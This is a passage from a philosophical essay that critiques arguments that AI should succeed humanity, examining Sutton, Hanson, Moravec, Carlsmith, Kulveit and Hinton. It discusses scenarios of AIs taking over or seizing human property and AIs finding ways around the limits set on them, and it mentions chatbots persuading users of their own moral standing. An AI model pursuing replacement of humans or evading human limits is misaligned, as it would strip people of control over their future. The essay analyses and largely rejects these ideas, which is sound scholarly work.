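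Elsewhere Sutton moves from forecast to advice much faster. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and adds, "in which case it should be embraced". In Shanghai in September 2025, he listed the four steps and then urged his listeners to embrace the result "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He needs a separate argument that the inevitable should be embraced, because plenty of things are both inevitable and unwelcome.

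### Stars, life and designed minds

In his best attempt at that argument, Sutton asks people to take the point of view of the universe. He divides its history into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things can replicate without understanding what they copy, as parents do when they make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. He says a designed mind is one whose workings we understand, so we can change it at will, and it can design others.

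Current AI doesn't fit this description well. Engineers design a training procedure, and it produces a network whose inner workings they mostly can't explain. Patel raised this worry when he spoke of power going to "entities we don't fully understand". By Sutton's standard, handing the world to such systems now would not complete the move from replication to design.

The later stages also don't replace the earlier ones. Stars kept shining after planets formed, and bacteria are still everywhere, billions of years after more complex life appeared. If the history of the universe sets any precedent, it is that designed minds would join living ones rather than replace them.

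The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a grander version of this argument. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how he generalized from the rapid improvement of microchips to a law of accelerating returns that runs from the Big Bang to a universe saturated with intelligence. He has called the Singularity, the point at which human and machine intelligence fuse, our "destiny".

Effective accelerationists appeal to physics. In a text that Kulveit quotes, Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, cites the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation. England proposes that matter driven by a steady source of energy can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse that energy better. Verdon infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy spread too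 thinly to use). One goal of his movement is to speed up this process.

The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem about how likely a process is to run backwards. In its simplest form,

probability of the process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(entropy produced ÷ *k*),

where *k* is a constant of nature. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to undo itself. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reversal, and doesn't rank one possible future against another. A pile of firewood would produce a great deal of entropy by burning, and it can still sit in a shed for years.

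Even if Verdon were right about the physics, he would still need a reason to want the outcome that physics makes likely. Burning a library disperses energy faster than reading in it, and a paperclip maximiser would be very good at capturing free energy, but neither fact is a reason to want these things. If the goal is to increase entropy, the end point is a thin, cold gas in which nothing happens.

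### From "next" to "better"

Victorian writers also looked to evolution for moral guidance. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, a prominent public defender of Darwin, answered them in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He said the struggle for existence has "no sort of relation to moral ends", and that a society makes ethical progress by combating it. Evolution, he argued, produced both thieves and philanthropists, so we can't appeal to it to prefer one over the other. He also thought his opponents confused "fittest" with "best", when "fittest" only means suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, for example, the fittest plants there might be lichens.

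Sutton's version is harder to dismiss because he expects the winners to be intelligent, and most people value intelligence. But they mostly value it together with other things, such as curiosity or kindness, which the fourth step leaves out.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a related point in *Principia Ethica* (1903), mainly against Herbert Spencer, who had treated more evolved conduct as better conduct. Someone can agree that a thing is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so Moore concluded that "more evolved" and "good" can't mean the same thing. Philosophers dispute this style of argument, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O even though it is. But Moore also noticed that Spencer seemed to be judging conduct by the pleasure it brought, which would make evolution at most a clue to what brings pleasure. If successionists think that what comes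 next is better, they likewise have to say what makes it better and why we should expect evolution to produce it.

John Dewey (1898), in *Evolution and Ethics*, replied that Huxley had overdrawn the contrast and had not really given up his evolutionary convictions. For Dewey, human society is part of nature, and where people punish cruelty and reward cooperation, decent people are the fit ones. That seems right, and it means that how good the winners are depends on the conditions people set, which is a reason to set them carefully before the competition starts.

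Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes what might happen if nobody controlled evolution. In one scenario, people upload their minds and find that they profit by replacing parts of them with standard modules that do the same work more cheaply. Those who replace more of themselves prosper, and eventually the economy is full of intelligent processes but nobody in it is conscious. In the other scenario, minds remain but do nothing except work. Humour, art and play may have spread among our ancestors partly because they showed off a person's qualities to mates and allies. If future minds can check one another's qualities directly, such displays would waste time.

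Small advantages would be enough. Suppose two populations start at the same size, and one grows 1 per cent faster each year because its members never take a day off. After 500 years it is about 145 times as large as the other and makes up more than 99 per cent of the total.

Bostrom offered these as possibilities, not forecasts, but they are enough to show that what comes next need not be better. His remedy was to change what evolution favours, for instance by taxing minds that only compete and subsidising those with lives worth having. He thought this might require a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order. Sutton's argument begins with the premise that no such authority exists. If none ever will, succession looks harder to stop, but a good succession also looks harder to arrange, which undermines Sutton's advice.

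The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* that good values often needn't lose when they compete with other values. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser can copy its strategy exactly and differ only in what it finally does with the resources. If both sides are wasting resources on an arms race, both have a reason to make a deal to stop.

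Trouble comes from values that favour growth for its own sake, which Carlsmith compares to locusts. A locust-like mind might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else would do that. No deal could persuade the locusts to slow down, because burning and growing is what they want. Good agents may also be handicapped because they refuse to lie or steal, have frail humans to protect, or stop to think about whether their strategy causes suffering.

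How much the handicaps matter depends partly on where the civilisations start and which way they expand. If two civilisations expand in opposite directions, locusts that are 1 per cent faster get only about 3 per cent more space, since volume grows with the cube of distance. If they set out from the same place, the faster locusts reach every galaxy first. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how hard it would be to defend territory in space, and is wary of people who claim to know.

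He also thinks a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and the world. He is more doubtful that they would feel pleasure or be kind to the weak. Preventing such a world is also dangerous, because an authority strong enough to stop anyone from creating locust-like minds might become a tyranny, or just stop the world from learning anything new. Carlsmith compares such an authority to Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition.

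### No species is permanent

Successionists are right that humanity can't last forever unchanged. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours has existed for about 300,000. Even without computers, our remote descendants would not have been *Homo sapiens* as we know it. So opponents of succession who defend keeping humans exactly as they are forever are defending an outcome that was never possible.

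If machines will inevitably replace humanity, opponents should argue about how soon and by what route this should happen, and whether the machines would be worthy successors, instead of whether it will happen. But inevitability does not justify any particular replacement, just as the fact that everyone dies does not excuse a doctor for neglecting a patient.

When Patel compared AI with a future generation of humans, Sutton asked whether he meant something like the Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. But Neanderthals were mostly our cousins rather than our ancestors, although many living people carry a little of their DNA. They died out around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. If that is the precedent, it doesn't suggest that a species should welcome its successors.

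Kulveit thinks successionists often rely on a motte-and-bailey. They defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, then behave as if they had defended the bold claim that whatever form we get by default will be good. The impermanence of species supports only the claim that succession may happen. Kulveit suggests that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to a successor, and that our first job is to become wiser.

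### Testing inevitability

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who claims that AI will transform society must assume that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the pattern of history holds steady over very long periods, and that technology keeps improving exponentially. Anyone who calls the change inevitable must be certain of all three.

Extrapolation has a poor record, both in predicting runaway growth and in predicting when growth will level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who prefers curves that flatten out, expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90.

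But Sutton's argument doesn't depend on exponential growth. His second and third steps require only that researchers eventually succeed, and AI has advanced so quickly that these steps now look safer than the first and fourth.

The first step is true today, but countries have managed to restrict dangerous technologies without a world government. For example, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Restricting superintelligence would be harder, because a ban would have to hold indefinitely. If a ban had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. So Sutton is probably right over long enough periods, unless people find a way to keep making failure less likely. But even a ban with a 1 per cent annual chance of failing would last 100 years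 on average, which would give people a long time to learn how to build better heirs.

Sutton would oppose the attempt. In the same abstract he argues that we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation. His reasons are respectable, and Carlsmith shares some of them. But Sutton is then recommending the same condition that he presents as a fact in the first step of his argument.

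The fourth step moves too quickly from intelligence to power. The cleverest people don't govern the rest of us, partly because power also depends on laws, property and numbers. The step is more plausible when we compare whole species, since humans dominate chimpanzees. But Carlsmith distinguishes those who do the work from those whose values direct it. Parents who hire a security guard still decide what the guard protects. He is sure that humans will be unable to compete as workers in the long run. Yet AI systems could in principle do all the work, and win all the contests, on behalf of human values. He finds this arrangement strange and doesn't claim it will happen. Succession would be inevitable only if the arrangement were impossible or people were certain to give it up.

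Even if Sutton is right, resistance could still delay the transition, secure better terms, or affect which machines take over. Sutton replied to Patel that most people have little influence over the future and that insisting it go one's own way is "kind of aggressive", so we would do better to focus on our own lives and families. That advice is sensible for most people, but less so for leading AI researchers, who have far more influence and who also impose a future on everyone else if they build a successor.

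He did say that any change should be voluntary, and called this a very important point. But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. If people are free to refuse, succession may not happen, and agreeing to something that will happen regardless doesn't make it voluntary.

### How believing it could make it happen

Belief in inevitability also affects the outcome. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superintelligent machines would be so great that people would do anything to get them first. Fisher and Severini add that if such machines become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe they were.

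Suppose two companies would both prefer that nobody build a superintelligence, but each would rather build one than be left behind. The table shows one company's payoffs in this game.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other company builds, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average and building is worth 2 − *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is less than a half. If both companies think restraint is likely, both hold back and get 3. If both think the technology is coming regardless, both build and get 1, and the outcome appears to confirm their belief.

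Real companies may not have these preferences, and one that wanted succession would build regardless of what its rival did. But Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil reason similarly in *The future of AI is already written*, which Kulveit quotes. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. Sutton is also building AI. He co-founded Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, aims to make agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from us.

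### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

In a 2025 essay, Kulveit argues that successionism spreads because it eases the tension of working on a dangerous technology. That explanation applies most of all to people like these. Kulveit traces the tension to several sources. Almost nobody wants to see themselves as the villain. Builders may also grieve at the thought of human skill becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. And centuries of evidence that technology makes life better are hard to reconcile with the idea that the next technology might kill everyone.

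Kulveit compares this tension to a store of energy available to any idea that makes the builder a hero and promises a good future. Some people settle for "it's better if the good guys build it", but successionism relieves the tension more completely because it turns what they fear into an achievement. It draws on contempt for human failings, the campaign against speciesism and the notion of AIs as our children. Kulveit adds that chatbots may now spread such ideas themselves, since chatbots that persuade users of their moral standing can get more attention and protection.

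This story is plausible, but Kulveit gives no measurements to support it. He predicts that the tension should be strongest among people who are socially closest to the development of advanced AI, which a survey could test by comparing researchers at the leading companies with similar programmers elsewhere. Butler and Moravec had described machine successors long before anyone worked at a modern AI company, so the tension can't explain where the idea came from, though it might explain why the idea is popular now.

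A successful survey would not show that successionism is false either, since a comforting belief can still be true. Kulveit believes that successionism is both false and dangerous, but he says that his explanation does not address whether it is true, and he gives his counter-arguments separately. The explanation can still weaken one kind of evidence for successionism. If builders would find the view attractive whether or not it were true, the fact that many clever builders hold it is only weak evidence that it is true.

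One commenter objected that somebody could write much the same essay about people who fear AI, and Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about them. Sutton in effect made a short version of that argument in his 2025 Shanghai speech, when he said that "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" were stoking the fear of AI. Some of them may be doing so, but that wouldn't make AI safe.

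## The comparison with children who surpass their parents

One of the comforting ideas on Kulveit's list was that AIs are our children. It is also an argument, and an appealing one, because nearly everybody hopes that children will do well:

1. Good parents welcome children who outdo them.
2. AIs are our children in the sense that matters.
3. So we should welcome AIs that outdo us.

Hans Moravec gave the comparison its usual name, "mind children". *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes him forecasting in 1987 that machines would become something "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". A year later, in *Mind Children*, he wrote that people would live off the machines' work for a while, but that the machines would then leave to seek their fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away".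 By 1999 he thought that making artificial descendants who surpassed us as far as possible was the noblest role humanity could have, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him.

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, borrowed Moravec's phrase and answered his own question, "Yes, but they will be our children." He added that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job is to see that their work doesn't go to waste. But much of his article is about replacing worn-out parts of the human brain until we become machines. Someone who does that, if she survives the process, becomes the machine rather than its parent.

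Sutton told Patel that we can think of AIs as our offspring and take pride in what they achieve, or think of them as something other than us and be horrified. He said this felt like a choice to him. If it is a choice, the comparison can't show that people who choose differently have made a mistake.

In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson calls AIs "literally our descendants". His argument widens the word "gene" to cover whatever in us shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants. He says most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. In his view, people are now giving AIs a tendency to value things like laughter, friendship, music and law, and those AIs will tend to pass it on to the AIs they help to build.

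This makes it very easy to be someone's descendant. A teenager in Osaka who plays chess and jazz trumpet would be descended from Indian courtiers and New Orleans bandsmen, but they wouldn't owe her an inheritance. Hanson also says that natural selection favours instincts that put descendants first, however strange those descendants are. Even if it does, Huxley's reply to the evolutionary moralists of his day applies here.

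### How alike are they?

People who use the comparison seldom say which features of childhood they mean. AI systems that learn from human writing have only some of those features.

| Feature | Human children | AI systems trained on human writing | How good is the likeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal origin | Parents conceive them without choosing most of their traits | Companies build them on purpose, to do work | Partial, since both exist because of us |
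| Inherited traits | Genes supply human drives and feelings | They have no genes and no bodily needs | Poor |
| Culture | They pick it up from the people around them | They pick it up from more writing than anyone could read | Good |
| Upbringing | A few people care for them for years | Engineers reward some outputs and discourage others | Poor |
| Shared values | They have much in common with their parents, even when they rebel | They often sound as if they share ours, but nobody can yet tell how deep this goes | Unclear |
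| Overlap of generations | Parents and children share decades, and power passes slowly | People live through many generations of machines | Partial |
| Affection | It usually runs both ways | Some people love their chatbots, and nobody knows whether anything loves them back | Half, at best |
| Pace of change | Children have much the same abilities as their parents | A new system can far outdo one from the year before | Poor |
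| Whether the parents survive | Parents die, but the human family continues | In replacement, the human family ends | None, in replacement |

Machines most resemble our children in inheriting our culture, but this supports Hanson's argument more than Sutton's. Sutton thinks that imitating human text is a poor way to achieve intelligence. He told Patel that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and he wants his agents to do the same. His machines would therefore learn as children do but without inheriting our culture, so the more his research succeeds, the less reason there will be to call them our children.

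According to Huxiu, Moravec formed his gentle picture of parents and children when he expected programmers to write an AI's motives in code, down to the last detail. Neural networks learn from data instead, and he now doubts that people can hold them to any limits, since they already find ways around the ones we set. He thinks we will have to make way for them anyway. This change makes AI more like a child, because parents can't write a child's motives either, but Moravec's peaceful picture depended on having that control.

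He was once confident that machines would feel affection for us, or at least act as if they did. In a 1995 profile in Wired, he said that in the long run robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were. The New Atlantis objects that a wish to bring back dead ancestors comes from love or curiosity, which are human traits, so we can't count on machines having either. That conclusion is too hasty for machines that learn from human writing, which is full of both. But a system that can write a moving letter to a dead grandmother doesn't necessarily miss anyone.

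The family comparison is also hard to sustain because we would have little chance to bring up children who think so much faster than we do. Minsky expected that we could design mind children to think a million times faster, so that half a minute would seem to them like a year and an hour like a whole human life.

### Our human descendants may be strangers too

Hanson has a better argument, which doesn't depend on calling AIs our children. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he points out that our human descendants were never going to share our values either. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the speed of technology and the economy, and that this speed will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

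If the world changed at fifty times today's pace, someone who lived to eighty would see as much change as now takes 4,000 years. The people running the world in her old age might have values that appalled her, and they would be far more powerful than she was. In AI safety terms they would be "unaligned", meaning they would not want what she wants. Yet few of us claim a right to control what our great-grandchildren think.

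Hanson had made a similar point in 2012, in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had warned that advanced machines might destroy the things we value. In the reply, reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants" in a passage of theirs and argued that the worry was still the same. He called people "value totalitarians" if they would hold back progress until they could permanently set their successors' values. Parents do teach their children values, he said, but we are revolted by the thought of children too thoroughly brainwashed to question what they learned. He still granted that value totalitarianism should be among the options considered.

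Anyone who objects to AI only because its values would differ from ours faces a serious problem. If the values of the year 3000 would horrify us anyway, it isn't obvious why it should matter whether the beings who hold them are biological.

The main reply is that human children share far more with us than Hanson allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, made part of this case in *The Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). Treating a baby with love tends to produce a kinder adult because the baby's brain is already built to respond that way. Raising an AI lovingly won't have the same result if the AI lacks that built-in response, just as a lever does nothing once it is detached from its machine.

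Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals*, a written conversation with Scott Alexander. Alexander imagined a small boy who is punished for stealing a cookie, learns the rule "never steal", and never revises it. Yudkowsky replied that the Soviets had also thought people had no innate instincts and that rewards and punishments could shape them at will. They tried to produce a New Soviet Human and failed. Yudkowsky himself called this answer "facile", and it rests on a single experiment in which many other factors were at work. But the failure does suggest that culture acts on a human nature it can't easily rewrite.

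A baby from ancient Egypt, adopted into a modern family, would probably grow up much like the other children in the street. People who disagree about slavery, gods and the duties of wives have all loved their friends, laughed at pompous men and grieved for their dead. So Hanson's first assumption is true within limits, and those limits come from what babies are born with. Nobody has shown that AI systems have the same traits, although learning to predict human writing may give them some. One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* thinks we would need models built much more like human brains before "raising it like a child" could produce a trustworthy AI.

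This reply is weaker for more distant descendants. Once people can edit their children's genes or redesign their brains, human nature might drift as far as culture has. Yudkowsky's point is therefore a good reason to trust our grandchildren more than we trust machines, but it doesn't extend well to whoever is alive in a million years.

Even if Hanson is right that human values will drift, it doesn't follow that we should relax about AI. Most of us leave our distant descendants alone partly because we assume they will turn out all right. A woman who somehow learned that her great-grandchildren would torture people for fun would try to do something about it, perhaps by founding a school. If human values are likely to become monstrous, we should worry about that as well as about AI.

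The charge of brainwashing also assumes that there is already someone to brainwash. One reply beneath Hanson's 2012 comment compares two ways of building an AI, one producing a friendly mind and the other an unfriendly one. Somebody chooses the design in either case, so if choosing the friendly one counts as brainwashing the AI to like us, choosing the unfriendly one equally counts as brainwashing it not to. The same writer observes that we could call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon our "child" without concluding that we should treat it as we treat our sons and daughters. Anyone who compares AIs to children therefore has to show that they resemble children in the respects that matter.

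Hanson's objection to control is stronger once a mind exists, because altering it to remove its doubts would then affect someone, at least if the machine is a moral patient. Much of what developers do today could count as either forming a new mind or altering an existing one, because they train a system in stages and later stages change the values that earlier ones produced.

### Why children don't usually kill their parents

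Hanson's 2023 post lists three ways in which the standard AI disaster differs from ordinary change: the descendants are metal instead of flesh, the change comes faster, and a single AI does it all. He concedes that the last difference makes obsolete humans less likely to keep their property. Readers noticed that the list omits the fact that everybody dies, which one commenter said also looks important.

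Hanson answers this in a note added later. He argues that anyone who thinks AIs are much more dangerous than human descendants must believe that human descendants are much less likely than AIs to kill the generations before them, and he asks readers how sure they are of that. We have a fair amount of evidence about human descendants. Young adults in every generation have been strong enough to kill the old, and although some societies abandoned old people during famines, in most times and places the young have fed them.

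In another Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson explains, with little appeal to love, why today's workers don't gang up on retired people, kill them and take their savings. He says economists think the main deterrents are laws, social disapproval and the fear that one such revolution would make the next one easier. He expects the same forces to restrain AIs, which he says companies will design to fit into human jobs and will watch closely.

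But workers have a reason to protect pensioners because they expect to become pensioners themselves, whereas an AI will never become a human. It might still expect a newer model to replace it, and so favour a rule that the powerful must leave the obsolete alone. This is perhaps the most promising form of Hanson's argument. However, AIs could adopt a rule that protects only obsolete AIs. Human societies have often carefully protected one group's property while taking another's.

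Hanson also compares people who want to restrain AI with people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth in case the settlers' descendants came back and killed everyone. He thinks such a ban would be foolish, because the settlers' descendants would be our descendants too. But if some groups of settlers were much more likely than others to come back armed, it would be sensible to care who went. Moravec imagined a case much like this. Huxiu reports that he thought robots might evolve in space and then return to destroy what remained of their biological ancestors, and that the prospect didn't seem to trouble him much. When the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told him in a debate that he was talking about genocide, Moravec reflected that no species lasts forever.

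### What parents are proud of

Good parents, then, don't always welcome a child who outdoes them, but they would welcome one like Nadia. Suppose she is the daughter of two bakers and is far cleverer than either of them. She becomes an engineer and earns twenty times what they do. She pays off their mortgage, rings on Sundays, and corrects her father's misunderstanding of his pension. Her parents proudly tell everyone in the shop about her.

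Now suppose that Nadia has the same gifts and the same career, but at thirty she finds a flaw in the deeds to her parents' house. She uses it to take the house from them, then rents it to tenants who pay well and make better use of the rooms. If parental pride depended only on success, her parents should be at least as proud of her as they would be of the kinder Nadia, since she has achieved just as much and gained a house.

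They may still love her. Parents go on loving children who rob them. So their love can survive the eviction, but it doesn't make them think the eviction was good. It explains why Nadia's success delights them more than a clever stranger's would. If a stranger had paid off the mortgage, they would have been grateful and impressed, but not proud.

So pride in a child seems to require both the bond and her success, while approval of how she uses that success depends on her character. Successionists who appeal to parenthood mostly argue for the bond, by saying that we made AIs or that AIs carry our culture. If they are right, we may have reason to care about AIs and to be pleased when things go well for them, but the bond would give us no reason to let them take our place.

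A successionist could answer that children inherit the house when their parents die, and nobody calls this theft. But people die of old age whether or not they have heirs, while a species doesn't have to die out. In Moravec's comparison, the aged parents who silently fade away represent billions of people, many of them young.

If AIs are humanity's children, they are siblings of human children, and a good parent doesn't leave everything to the cleverest child and nothing to the rest. The comparison avoids this objection only if people stop having human children, since children who are never born can't be deprived of an inheritance. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner host who seemed to look forward to this. He told guests who worked in AI that they were the last generation who would need to think about "procreating biologically",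 because people could upload their minds instead. But someone who decides to have no human children because the machines will be enough has already accepted that machines can take their place, which is what the comparison was meant to show.

The comparison better defends a milder outcome. In his April 2023 Quillette essay, Hanson describes a future in which AIs slowly come to own most of the world's wealth, perhaps because they are more patient or more productive. People live comfortably but no longer run things. This is like Nadia taking over the bakery after showing for years that she runs it better, which plenty of parents would welcome. But those parents would have known her for thirty years and would have somewhere else to live. Hanson concedes that if AI took over the economy suddenly, most people might starve without charity, and he proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide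 portfolio if robots took most jobs.

### What makers owe the minds they make

Successionists use the comparison to say what parents should give up for their children, but they say less about what parents have to do for them in the meantime. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that if we create minds with moral standing like our own, we will owe them more than we owe human strangers, because we will be responsible for their existence and, to a large extent, for what they are like and whether they are happy. They compare the relationship to that of a parent to a child, or a god to a creature.

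They imagine someone who builds a robot with a humanlike mind and pays ten dollars a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, he decides he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he tells it to be thankful for the time it has had, since it owes its whole life to him. Most people find this as monstrous as they would if a father said it to his son. Creating someone doesn't entitle the creator to end their life.

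If AIs are our children, the companies that make them are treating them badly. They own them, rent them out by the hour and retire them when a better model comes along. Moravec expected people to live off the labour of their mind children before fading away, which sounds more like child labour than parenthood. Hanson is consistent. He argues that we shouldn't enslave AIs that could resent it, because they might revolt and because it would damage our relations with them. He also thinks freeing them would cost their owners little, because he too expects AI wages to fall to subsistence, which would leave owners little profit from enslaving them.

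Parental duties begin before birth. People who know they can't look after a baby usually think they should wait, and those who do have children usually have them one at a time. Minsky asked how many mind children we should produce, what they should know, and who should decide what they are like. There are no agreed answers, and a couple who hadn't settled such questions about a baby might sensibly put off having one. So anyone who takes the comparison with parenthood seriously has a reason to build such minds slowly, although people tend to mention mind children when they want to speed things up.

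In their later essay *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza ask what kind of character a maker may give an AI. In one of their examples, engineers build a conscious probe that wants nothing more than to dive into the Sun, sending back data until it burns up. Schwitzgebel and Garza think something is wrong even though the probe goes gladly, because its makers gave it too little regard for its own life. They want designers to leave humanlike AIs able to question the values they start with.

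This creates a conflict with safety. An AI that puts human interests above its own is less likely to harm us, but on this view it may be like a child raised to be a servant. Developers can avoid the conflict for now if their systems aren't moral patients. Otherwise, like parents of teenagers, they have to decide how much freedom to give a mind whose character they can't yet check, but an AI, unlike a teenager, can copy itself.

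Parents owe their children care, a decent start and eventually independence, but they have no duty to step aside for them. A father who ended his life so that his daughter could have his flat would have misunderstood what she needed from him.

### Hinton's machine mother

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, down the corridor from Moravec, who didn't take the work seriously. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he reversed Moravec's comparison, with the AI as the mother and humanity as the baby.

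Hinton starts from the problem of controlling something cleverer than we are. He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. Evolution gave her instincts and hormones that make its crying hard to bear and make her care about its welfare, often more than her own. He proposed giving AIs something like a maternal instinct before they surpass us. Most mothers wouldn't switch off their concern for their baby if they could, because they don't want the baby to die, and he hoped that machines able to rewrite themselves would likewise keep their concern for us. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an AI.

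The proposal has one great advantage over Moravec's. A mother loves her particular baby, and she would refuse to swap it for a happier one that needed less milk. An AI that cared about us in this way wouldn't be persuaded by Shiller's argument for artificial replacement, however much better off the replacements would be.

But a baby controls very little. It can wake its mother at night, but she decides where they live and what it eats. If Hinton's plan worked, machines would run the world and keep people alive and well looked after. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with his framing and said she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

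A good mother spends twenty years helping her child become independent, and the child ends up as her equal. Humanity would presumably never catch up with a superintelligence, so a beloved dog may be a better comparison for our position than a child. There are worse futures, and Hinton thinks the likely alternative is that machines replace us. But people who would accept this future to avoid being replaced may not want to aim for it.

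Maternal instinct isn't perfectly reliable either. Mothers in many species abandon weak young when food is short, and a small number of human mothers harm their children. The human species can survive some bad mothers because it has so many mothers, but if a single AI were looking after everybody, it would have to be a good one.

### Tools, immigrants, aliens and conquerors

People who reject the family picture usually have another in mind, such as AI as a tool. On this view, AI has no interests of its own, whoever uses it is responsible for what it does, and its success is no more reason for pride than a drill's. Hanson himself wrote in 2023 that most AIs were just tools, though he thought it made sense to speak of some of them as having desires. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, treated being a tool as a stage. Sticks and stones were very unlike us, but many later tools resemble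 us, and he thought they were beginning to have minds. He put the best robots of the time on a level with simple invertebrates. If tools can gradually turn into minds, someone could be right to call one machine a tool but wrong to call the next model one, and might not notice the difference.

Anyone who calls AIs immigrants assumes that they have interests, that they are joining a society that already has rules, and that its members may decide whom to admit and on what terms. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) argues for "a strict immigration policy for machine minds". The bioethicist Nicholas Agar warned in 2010 that radically enhanced humans would become a hostile overclass. Even if they meant well, he thought, we would live under a power we couldn't understand. Hughes, a transhumanist whom Agar was arguing against, still thinks this is a weak objection to enhancing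 people gradually and democratically, but he now thinks it is a strong objection to building completely alien minds.

The comparison with immigrants fits AI badly in some ways, and the differences make strict rules easier to defend. A refugee who is turned away may have nowhere to go, but if we decline to build an AI, no one exists to be turned away. Immigrants also belong to the same species as their hosts and can't quickly make a million copies of themselves. Someone can therefore object to harsh immigration rules for people without objecting to harsh rules for machines. Once an AI exists and has interests, however, deleting it looks much worse than deporting a person.

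Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI comes from mistakenly picturing it as an alien that comes from somewhere else and has little in common with us. He blames an old instinct to treat strangers as enemies. He is right that AI doesn't come from elsewhere, but people who call it alien often mean that its mind works in ways we don't understand, which can be true even of a mind we built and trained on our books. In any case, an AI's goals matter more than its origin, since kind aliens would be better company than the Nadia who took the house.

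People who fear AI as a conqueror assume that its interests conflict with ours and that it has the power to win. Often they also assume that all AIs will be on the same side. Hanson doubts that they will be, because he expects many companies to make many competing AIs, and the best in each field to have rivals nearly as good. Clever people also have diverse interests, and they have never banded together against everyone else. But conquerors have rarely needed to unite their own kind. Cortés took Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards and many thousands of local allies who had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. Hanson accepts that some coalition of AIs and people might seize what others own, as human coalitions have done before.

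A conqueror can also be the child of the ruler he overthrows. In 1658 Aurangzeb, a gifted general, took the Mughal throne from his father, Shah Jahan. The empire grew larger under Aurangzeb than it had ever been, but he kept his father prisoner in the fort at Agra for the rest of Shah Jahan's life and later had two of his own brothers executed.

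## Whether siding with humans is a prejudice

Parents favour their own children without thinking them better than other people's, and few people call this a prejudice. Favouring humans over machines may be just as innocent, or it may be more like favouring white people over black people. Page was comparing it to racism when he called Musk a specieist. The argument is that if someone's race or sex is no reason to give their interests less weight, then neither is having a mind that runs on silicon.

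The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer, whose definition appears in *Science and Speciesism*, meant by it "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species. He was thinking of farms and laboratories, but his argument doesn't mention animals in particular. Jaquet, in *What’s Wrong with Speciesism*, sets it out in three steps:

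1. Like interests deserve equal consideration.
2. If they do, then a human's interest deserves no more consideration than an equal interest of a non-human.
3. So nobody's interests should count for more just because their owner is human.

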